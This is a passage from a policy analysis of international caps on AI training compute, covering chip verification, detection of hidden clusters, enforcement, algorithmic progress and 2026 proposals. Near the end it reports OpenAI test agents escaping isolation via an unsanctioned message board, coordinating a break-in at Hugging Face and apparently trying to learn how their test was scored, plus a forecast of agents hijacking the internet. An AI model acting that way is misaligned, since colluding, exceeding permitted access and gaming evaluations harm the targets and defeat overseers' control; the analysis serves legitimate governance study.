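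Inspectors could verify a job by re-running part of it, but only in a data centre that every government trusted not to leak secrets. No such data centre exists, and building one might take years, since each side would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Inspectors could also measure a chip's power use while it runs a job whose code they have read, then check that later readings match, so they would need to see the code only once.

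Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could have the operator divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between them. Each pod could serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could use cameras and visits to check whether anyone had changed the cables, without reading any code. The limits might hinder permitted work with images and video, and they would be less effective if new training methods needed less communication between chips.

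This works much better for a high cap than for a low one. A pod of 128 H100s, working alone, would need about 250 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in nine days. Inspectors under that agreement would therefore still have to find out what each pod was doing.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to sort verification methods into six layers. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, which either intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. Baker and colleagues consider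 the layers that rely on people the most ready, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect that states will be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A project that reaches 10^24 FLOP in 12 days on a thousand H100s is smaller and shorter than that, so the six layers are better evidence that governments could verify a high cap than a low one.

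*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, its verification plans combine inspectors and cameras with devices on and beside the chips, as do those of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart. The table shows the state of the main tools, based on estimates by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues.

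| Tool | What it would show | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site holds, and whether they stay there | Only access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any kind of violation | Little preparation |
| Limits on connections | That chips cannot train together at scale | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Power measurements | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared job | Up to two years, then mass production |
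| Re-running jobs | Whether a job happened as declared | A data centre all sides trust |
| Secure processor added beside a chip | What the chip computes and which chips it works with | One to three years |
| Controls built into new chips | The same, possibly without inspectors on site | Two to five years |

Some of the most attractive controls have not been built. Nobody has produced an AI chip that can prove its location, stop after a fixed number of operations or shut down when a regulator declines to renew its licence, securely enough to withstand a government that possesses it. An H100 already has a secret digital key that could identify it and a mode for running code that its owner cannot read, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that either is secure enough. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, knew of no significant progress and still expected the work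 to take two to five years. They thought that adding controls to existing chips might take only one or two years, provided that governments already knew where the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten still listed unsolved problems in 2026.

As a last resort, the draft agreement requires chips to be switched off wherever inspectors cannot be sure what they are doing, and inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fallback when they judge this task solvable. Weak verification tools therefore need not let violators through, but they would make the cap far more burdensome, since people would lose models they could otherwise have kept using. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make the checks credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, which would remove one reason to refuse the checks.

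### Keeping new chips inside the system

New chips are much easier to track than old ones because only a handful of companies make up the chip supply chain. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 sites that make the processors for cutting-edge AI chips. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would begin at these sites and continue through memory production, packaging, testing and assembly until the chips were installed at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

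After installation, each government would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. The international agency would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

Members could normally buy chips from each other, but the agency would by default block sales to countries outside the agreement. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing new ones.

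Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be technically sufficient today and would remain so under a lower cap, because officials would track every chip individually. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Enforcement would be more complicated in China, whose domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips. Its government would have to open those factories to inspection too.

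American export controls already do part of this work. The United States restricted sales of high-performance chips to China in October 2022 and later extended the controls to other countries. A cap could make use of several parts of them:

- They define an AI chip by its total performance, its performance relative to its size, or its marketing for data centres. Scher and Thiergart simply adopt that definition.
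- Exporters need a licence to sell such chips to restricted countries, which creates a record of the buyer.
- They also cover equipment for making advanced chips, so they limit where new factories can appear.

Export controls do not restrict what an American company does with its chips at home, and they have not kept chips out of China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s by late 2025. Scher and Thiergart wanted the United States to track resales closely and to require large cloud companies to report where their AI data centres were. They acknowledged that tighter controls could speed up the growth of China's chip industry, which would give inspectors more factories to watch.

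The larger mismatch is that the controls are meant to keep China behind, while a global cap would need China as a partner. Shavit suggested that the United States and China could agree on permitted uses for the restricted chips and verify compliance, which might allow Washington to relax its bans. Baker and colleagues add that American chip companies could then sell more. The controls may be most useful for securing a cap if the United States offers to loosen them.

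### Finding chips that nobody declared

Existing chips are the hardest part of enforcing a cap. If new chips are tracked reliably, governments need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins, but any cluster they miss in that search stays outside the rules.

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI that cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only about 15% of all the chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites.

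Satellites can help find the buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above that level. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof, and at 100 the whole facility looks ordinary from outside. Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. There are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and many other businesses use that much power around the clock.

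The 10 MW limit comes from a single piece of open research, in which an image classifier found every facility above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones it was shown, a very small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

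Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful because they would not depend on satellites. Investigators could follow sales records, interview the people who build data centres, search suspicious sites and pay owners to bring in their chips. Under the draft's timetable, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth, and would take two years to reach MIRI's limit of 16. Most of the world's chips would come under monitoring early, since they are in relatively few buildings. But Scher and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily governments could find clusters of 1,000, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100. In their view, a country becomes safer only by reducing the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so registering a high percentage is not enough if the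 remainder could train a dangerous model.

### What an undetected cluster could train

Whether the detection limit matters depends on how long a cluster needs to break a cap. The table again assumes 10^15 useful FLOP/s per H100 and uses Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for facilities that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100s | Visible to satellites? | To 10^24 FLOP | To 10^25 FLOP | To 10^27 FLOP |
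|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Unreliably | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites could easily miss, would pass MIRI's cap in 12 days but would need 32 years to pass the 10^27 FLOP cap proposed by ControlAI and Aguirre. Even 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect, would need more than three years to pass the higher cap, which leaves time for a later image, an informer or a suspicious electricity bill to expose it. A government could therefore get much of its assurance from satellites when enforcing the higher cap, but would have to rely on chip records and inspections to enforce MIRI's.

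A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s, at the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, would break the high cap in under four months. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, which would make the total number of undeclared chips under one government's control matter more than the size of the largest building. This is one of their reasons for tracking chips rather than data centres. If the million or so chips that may be unaccounted for all belonged to one violator and worked perfectly together, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in 12 days. That is an extreme case, but it shows that even a high cap needs a fairly good register of chips.

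A lower cap leaves less room for mistakes in the chip register. If the register missed 10,000 chips, they would need years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but could exceed one of 10^24 in about a day. MIRI's cap is 10^24, so it needs the 16-chip rule and the right to search small sites. With the Pause Button's cap of 10^25, 1,000 missing chips would exceed the limit in about four months.

The high cap is easier to verify because it prohibits only the largest training runs. A government that couldn't enforce a cap of 10^24 could raise it until satellites could detect violations, but it would then have to allow models trained with up to a thousand times as much compute.

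### What happens after a violation

Researchers have written much more about catching violators than about how to respond to violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) leaves responses to future work, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss what happens after detection. MIRI's draft has the most detailed procedure. A government that suspected another would file a complaint, and the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the United States and China could jointly order a surprise inspection, and the accused would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If a violation was confirmed, the two governments could require more monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions.

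Sanctions and export controls are the mildest tools, but they work slowly. A violator cut off from new chips can't expand or replace its cluster, but it can keep training on the chips it has. Sanctions have also not always stopped determined governments. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite sanctions.

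The draft allows sabotage and military force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for these, including Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but a country that violates a compute cap might be China, Russia or the United States, all of which have them.

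The procedure would often be too slow to prevent a violation. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge a complaint. This delay is tolerable if the cap is well below the danger level. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, for instance, the cluster would need another 115 days to reach it, which is long enough for an inspection and some diplomacy. If the cap were closer to the danger level, other governments would have less time to respond to a violation and more reason to strike early. A lower cap therefore leaves more time for a peaceful response, although it is harder to verify.

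To keep a strike from starting a war, the draft would also have members agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression or retaliate against it. A country outside the agreement would not have made this promise, and a member might break it after an attack on its territory. A state could also strike based on its own reading of the evidence, and the United States and China would review the strike only afterwards. If one of them had struck the other, they would probably never agree on whether the strike was justified.

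Monitors could misidentify a site. A steady demand for 10 MW of electricity could come from a secret cluster, a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters to check that they are not disguised data centres. If a government refused to let inspectors in, its rivals would have to decide whether it was hiding a training run or protecting some other secret.

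Remote switches inside the chips could reduce the need for force. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's large clusters. This would be less violent than an airstrike, but each government would gain the power to shut down services on which the other's economy depended. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such controls. The switches would still have to be built, and they would work only on chips that contained them. If an undeclared cluster used older chips, a government that had exhausted diplomacy would still have to choose between sabotage, force and letting the training run continue, probably with weaker evidence than it would have in any other case.

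## Whether a fixed limit keeps its effect as training methods improve

Even if inspectors found every chip and nobody broke the cap, models trained within a limit of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP each would become more capable every year. A cap is useful only while the permitted compute is too little to produce a dangerous model. How long that lasts depends on how fast training methods and data improve, and on how much capability developers can add in ways the cap does not count.

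### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

The usual figure is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 usable language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting text from standard collections. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error:

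error = E + A ÷ (parameters)^α + B ÷ (training tokens)^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then added a bonus that depends on the calendar year, treating later developers as if they had more parameters and data than they really did. They chose the bonus that best fitted the 231 results. They estimated that the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months (a 2.8-fold fall each year), with a plausible range for the halving time of 5 to 14 months.

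If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would match a run of 3^5 × 10^24, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, today. A government that wanted to hold capability constant would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After 4.2 years, a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which MIRI's draft agreement requires no report.

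That estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers put much effort into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability improves with extra compute when the methods stay the same. It attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods and data, which it estimates reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Depending on the Llama family used, the estimate ranges from almost no reduction to fiftyfold.

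Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each of a series of test scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year in his weighted average. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show why such rates are believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and performed better.

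The individual lines are very noisy, though, ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest one begins with Grok-3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band with far less estimated compute. That gap arose because xAI had used much more compute than it needed to, not because methods improved tenfold in a week. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A critic who called his method unreliable still agreed that threefold was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

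Other estimates are closer to the old one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who can see unpublished results, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates to get 2.5-fold, though it gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviews the evidence and estimates tenfold.

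The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a 10^24 FLOP run to match Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Years to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates, mainly of running costs | 2.5× | 6.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 5.7 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 5.0 |
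| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 tests, without distilled models | 6× | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2.7 |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2.2 to 1.5 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be very fast, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. Frontier progress means reaching new capabilities with the same compute, and it may be slower. Scores also rise when developers train for the tests, so every estimate based on tests is too high.

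Laboratories with better methods may also choose to spend more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of methods and compute statistically. Epoch AI reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated rate of progress to as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate.

For a cap set below the frontier, the catch-up rate matters first, because developers under the cap would be trying to reproduce better models that already exist. Once they had done so, only the frontier rate would matter. Scher's sixtyfold rate therefore cannot be extended over five years to conclude that 10^24 FLOP will soon match 10^32. But the evidence suggests that MIRI's cap could allow a model as good as Grok 4 within two to six years, and a cautious government would plan for two years.

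### Whether methods would keep improving under a cap

All these rates come from a period when developers used more compute each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer a reason to expect slower progress under a cap. They trained small models with and without the main inventions since 2012 and found that most of the inventions saved little compute. The total gain for small models, including published estimates for inventions they did not test, was less than 100-fold, while the 2024 paper implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

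Much of the difference came from the switch to the transformer. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets gave an advantage of a few hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, a good part of the apparently steady progress came from a few old inventions whose benefits grew with the size of training runs. A limit on compute would then slow algorithmic progress as well.

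The study's largest models had under 30 million parameters, and it extrapolates the trend across several orders of magnitude to reach 2023 training budgets. Even if the finding holds, it helps a high cap more than a low one, because the gains already found at 10^24 FLOP would remain available to anyone training at that size. The cap would block only gains that appear in larger runs.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests the opposite. Barnett listed 36 inventions used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for each original paper. Half would have been possible on eight H100s, and a quarter needed hardly any computation. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and MIRI's cap would permit a single run 25,000 times that size.

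Barnett could not count failed experiments or the later work showing that an idea still helped in large models. A researcher can invent something like the transformer on a handful of chips, but may need a large run to learn how good it is. Under a cap, researchers could still come up with promising ideas, but many would go untested in large runs. Barnett also finds that the compute used to develop new inventions grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow research more in 2028 than it would have in 2020.

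Better training data could also weaken a fixed limit. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model improvements since GPT-2 with improvements in training text over roughly the same years. In its small experiments, most of the gain came from the text. GPT-2 learned from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas newer collections draw on the whole internet and use trained filters to select useful pages. Filtering text takes far less compute than training a frontier model, and anyone can copy the filtered text.

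The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a cap would slow progress. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that it would still have risen by about 0.3 with training compute held constant. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. OpenAI covered that distance in under two and a half years. At 0.3 units a year it would have taken three and a half, so a cap would have delayed GPT-5 by about a year. The uncertainty in the 0.3 figure is large (0.1 to 0.5 units a year), and the calculation assumes that research would carry on as before.

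### Gains outside the training total

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger pre-training run.

**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. Other individual post-training techniques have matched the effect of 5 to 30 times more training compute. Overall progress has also sped up. Frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, according to the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A cap that counts only pre-training compute would not cover any of these post-training gains. A cap that counts every stage would include the compute but not the improvement in technique, so a model trained with 10^24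 FLOP, including good reasoning training, might perform like an older one trained with 10^25.

The same trained model does better when it uses more compute at inference. A commenter on Scher's post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on a combined index of ten tests with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off. Unlike the gain from a better training method, this gain requires extra tokens each time the model is used. But according to Tadepalli, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has also been falling, by about 3.2-fold a year.

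In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that inference threatens a cap mainly if reaching a dangerous level of performance comes to require little compute. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If it became dangerous only when run on thousands of chips at once, inspectors would already be watching the sites able to do that. Aguirre's limit on operating speed addresses this case directly, and the other plans mostly do not.

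Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get most of the ability with a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for Llama 3.1 405B, a model distilled from it would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to MIRI's cap. A ratio from such a small model isn't reliable, but it shows how much an exemption for existing models could matter, since developers could distill from any of them.

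Distillation uses little compute to reproduce abilities that a larger model already has. Under a cap, it would help everyone match the best old model but would do much less to help anyone surpass it. Distillation is probably not the main source of the fast estimates. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 calculation and got similar results when they included them, though developers often do not disclose whether a model is distilled.

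Newer training methods let distant clusters work separately for longer and exchange less data than ordinary training requires. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used them to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, or 6% of MIRI's cap.

The technique makes a given run easier to hide, though no cheaper. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. About 80 such clusters, costing around $40 million in total at 2025 prices, could reach 10^25 FLOP in that time if the slow links between them did not reduce their output, though in practice they would. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, so that large models would not fit, and having internet providers look for the regular exchanges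 of data that joint training produces. He concedes that a competent violator might disguise these exchanges.

### Compute as a filter and compute as a ceiling

Critics of compute thresholds had made several of these points before the recent evidence. MIRI relies repeatedly on a 2024 critique by the computer scientist Sara Hooker in its own list of the weaknesses of thresholds. The link between compute and risk is uncertain, since a small run with good data can outperform a large one with bad data. Researchers know much less about the effect of compute used for post-training or inference than about that of compute used for pre-training. Regulators also lack agreed rules for counting operations.

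*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) went further and argued that the premise behind the thresholds was failing. Companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest big pre-training runs, and some leading researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Leading models were already training on about 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate put the world's total stock at 300 trillion. Caputo wrote that if progress moved to reasoning and other techniques, more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators who watched only the biggest training runs would miss some of them.

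He was about half right. Training runs kept growing in 2025, as Grok 4 shows, but Anthropic's statement about the modest size of most of its 2026 runs matches what he would have expected.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds in 2024 on narrower grounds, arguing that training compute makes a good first filter. It is easy to measure and known early, so a regulator can use it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what the developer must do. The filter can be crude because, if it catches a harmless model, the developer only loses some time on an evaluation.

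A cap blocks every model above the limit without further evaluation, including harmless ones, and may leave dangerous models below it unchecked. The case for using compute as a filter therefore supports the regulated thresholds in these plans much better than the strict ones. ControlAI and Aguirre add further checks below their caps, while MIRI relies more on setting its cap so low that nobody can train a dangerous model below it. Such a low cap would withstand most of Hooker's objections when the agreement began, but not after years of improvement in training methods.

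### Lower caps, post-training limits and research bans

One response is to lower the cap as methods improve, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 and most later plans allow. This could work for a few years, but over the periods campaigners have in mind, the cap would fall to levels that are hard to enforce. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would reach 10^24 after 6.3 years if it fell threefold a year, or after three years if it fell tenfold. A government that had chosen the higher cap because satellites could help enforce it would then face all the difficulties of finding small clusters. By the end of ControlAI's 20 years, threefold annual cuts would have lowered its cap to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in five minutes.

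Officials would also have to know how fast to lower the cap. Estimates of how quickly training methods improve range from 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year, so officials could easily lower the cap too little and allow dangerous models, or lower it too much and ban harmless ones. They could test new models trained at the cap and adjust it, but this would measure progress only after it had happened.

MIRI's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, addresses one way around the cap. Scher believed in 2025 that most models in his data had used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. A new model at the cap could therefore get about the usual amount, while the owner of Grok 4 could add only 0.02% of the model's original training compute. The limit would mostly hold back existing large models, which are the closest to being dangerous. But it would erode in the same way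 as the cap. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has informally estimated progress in post-training at threefold a year. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much in two years as 9 × 10^23 FLOP does now.

The remaining option is to slow the research itself. Barnett concluded in 2025 that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that doing so would also require legal restrictions. In *The Closing Window* he adds that any government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. He classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method that others already know.

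Barnett and Scher both helped write MIRI's draft agreement, so their evidence supports a conclusion they already held. But the evidence is awkward for advocates of caps, because faster improvement in methods makes a cap look more urgent to someone worried about superintelligence while making it less effective without the most controversial part of MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues accept that advances in development methods could make their agreement less effective. MIRI's list of approved methods, limited to those that predate the agreement, would keep secret discoveries out of declared data centres but not out of hidden ones.

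A research ban aimed at people may not be enough if AI systems can do the research. Tadepalli asks whether research by AI systems could sustain its own acceleration without new chips or extra staff. This requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the efficiency of the AI researchers, and also to let them take over enough of the remaining human tasks. He estimates this return on efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability.

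If Tadepalli's figures held, a fixed cap might soon fail, and lowering it once a year would be useless. However, the calculation leaves out any bottleneck from training compute, which a cap would create. Automated researchers that could not test their ideas in large runs might get stuck where human ones would. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a cap would slow automated research more than Tadepalli's figures suggest.

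### The jump when a cap is lifted

A different objection applies to temporary caps. While a cap lasts, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When it ends, developers can use all of them at once, and capability rises suddenly. Opponents of a pause call this stock of unused chips and methods an overhang. They argue that a sudden rise is more dangerous than steady progress because society gets no intermediate models to learn from.

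*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this numerically. It assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. It also assumes that research speeds up tenfold, for the same compute, between the point where AI can automate coding and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, that transition takes about 18 months at full speed, and the second half of it takes only three.

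If a two-year halt in AI progress comes first but chips keep accumulating, installed compute grows 16-fold in that time and research resumes at four times the pace. The same equations then give a transition of about six and a half months instead of 18. The world reaches the end point only roughly a year later than it would have without the halt, and it has about a third as long to react during the transition. If governments also stop the stock of chips from growing during the halt, the transition takes 18 months again and the end point is delayed by the full two years.

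The overhang therefore depends on several assumptions, and a treaty could change most of them.

- **Chips keep accumulating.** Companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for large training runs, although demand for inference could keep the factories busy. The Compute Pause Button's production quotas could limit the build-up.
- **Methods keep accumulating.** A research ban is meant to stop this, and limits on large experiments would slow it.
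- **The cap ends all at once.** Governments could raise it in steps instead, with time to test models at each level. They could do this only if the agreement ended by plan. If it collapsed, everyone would start racing on the same day with whatever they had.

Dependence on scale makes the second assumption harder to judge. If good methods can be found only in large runs, developers under a cap will discover fewer of them, and the overhang will be smaller. But some methods that researchers did find might be of no use until larger runs were allowed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. With compute frozen, capability levels off however much the algorithms improve. If many unused algorithms had accumulated by the time the cap rose, ten times the compute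 would raise the paper's index of capability a hundredfold, because each increase in compute would also bring more of those algorithms into use.

The same paper suggests that a long-lasting limit on compute would push researchers towards methods that suit small training runs. These methods would raise capability while the cap was still in place, which would weaken the cap but also reduce the jump in capability when it ended.

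Even where the overhang argument holds, it bears more on how to design and end a cap than on whether to have one. In the example above, the halt still delayed the end point by a year, even though chip stocks kept growing. The transition afterwards would be faster, which might be acceptable if researchers had used the extra year to learn how to control stronger models. If they had made no progress, governments would face the same danger with less time to respond.

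## 2026: calls to slow or ban frontier AI, and whether they limit compute

In 2026 many people who build frontier AI asked for a way to slow it down, and two members of the US Congress proposed to ban superintelligence. Most of the year's proposals would limit the pace of progress or what a model can do, rather than training compute. Anthropic promoted a compute figure, 10^25 FLOP, but only as a threshold for regulation.

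Outside the companies, the campaign group ControlAI was already going further by calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. In June, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama hosted an article by ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, who had worked on both the proposed 2023 cap of 10^24 FLOP and the later one of 10^27 FLOP.

### Laboratory staff ask for the option to slow down

The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement addressed to the US government. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,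 and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, with 867 named and 267 anonymous in a copy of the list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

The statement sets no limit and binds no company. It calls for the ability to slow down later, on the familiar grounds that nobody wants to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge would help in an assurance game, but an employee gives up little by signing and does not commit the employer.

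Some of the tools the signatories want would also help to enforce a compute cap, because inspectors need chip registers and ways to check what a data centre is doing whichever limit they enforce. But a cap on training compute would not necessarily limit automated research, since many copies of an existing model could do it without a training run near the cap. Of the earlier plans, Aguirre's limit on operating speed comes closest to covering this.

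### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

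The break-in did little damage, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He wants every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it, and mentions that Anthropic has had similar, less serious incidents.

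The break-in is mixed evidence for a training cap, because the agents ran on models that OpenAI had already trained. A cap adopted that month that exempted existing models, as MIRI's draft does, would have left those models in use. Preventing this kind of attack takes tighter control over how developers run large numbers of agents. Amodei's forecast is more relevant to a cap, because it depends on much more capable models arriving within a year, and a low enough cap might delay them.

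### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

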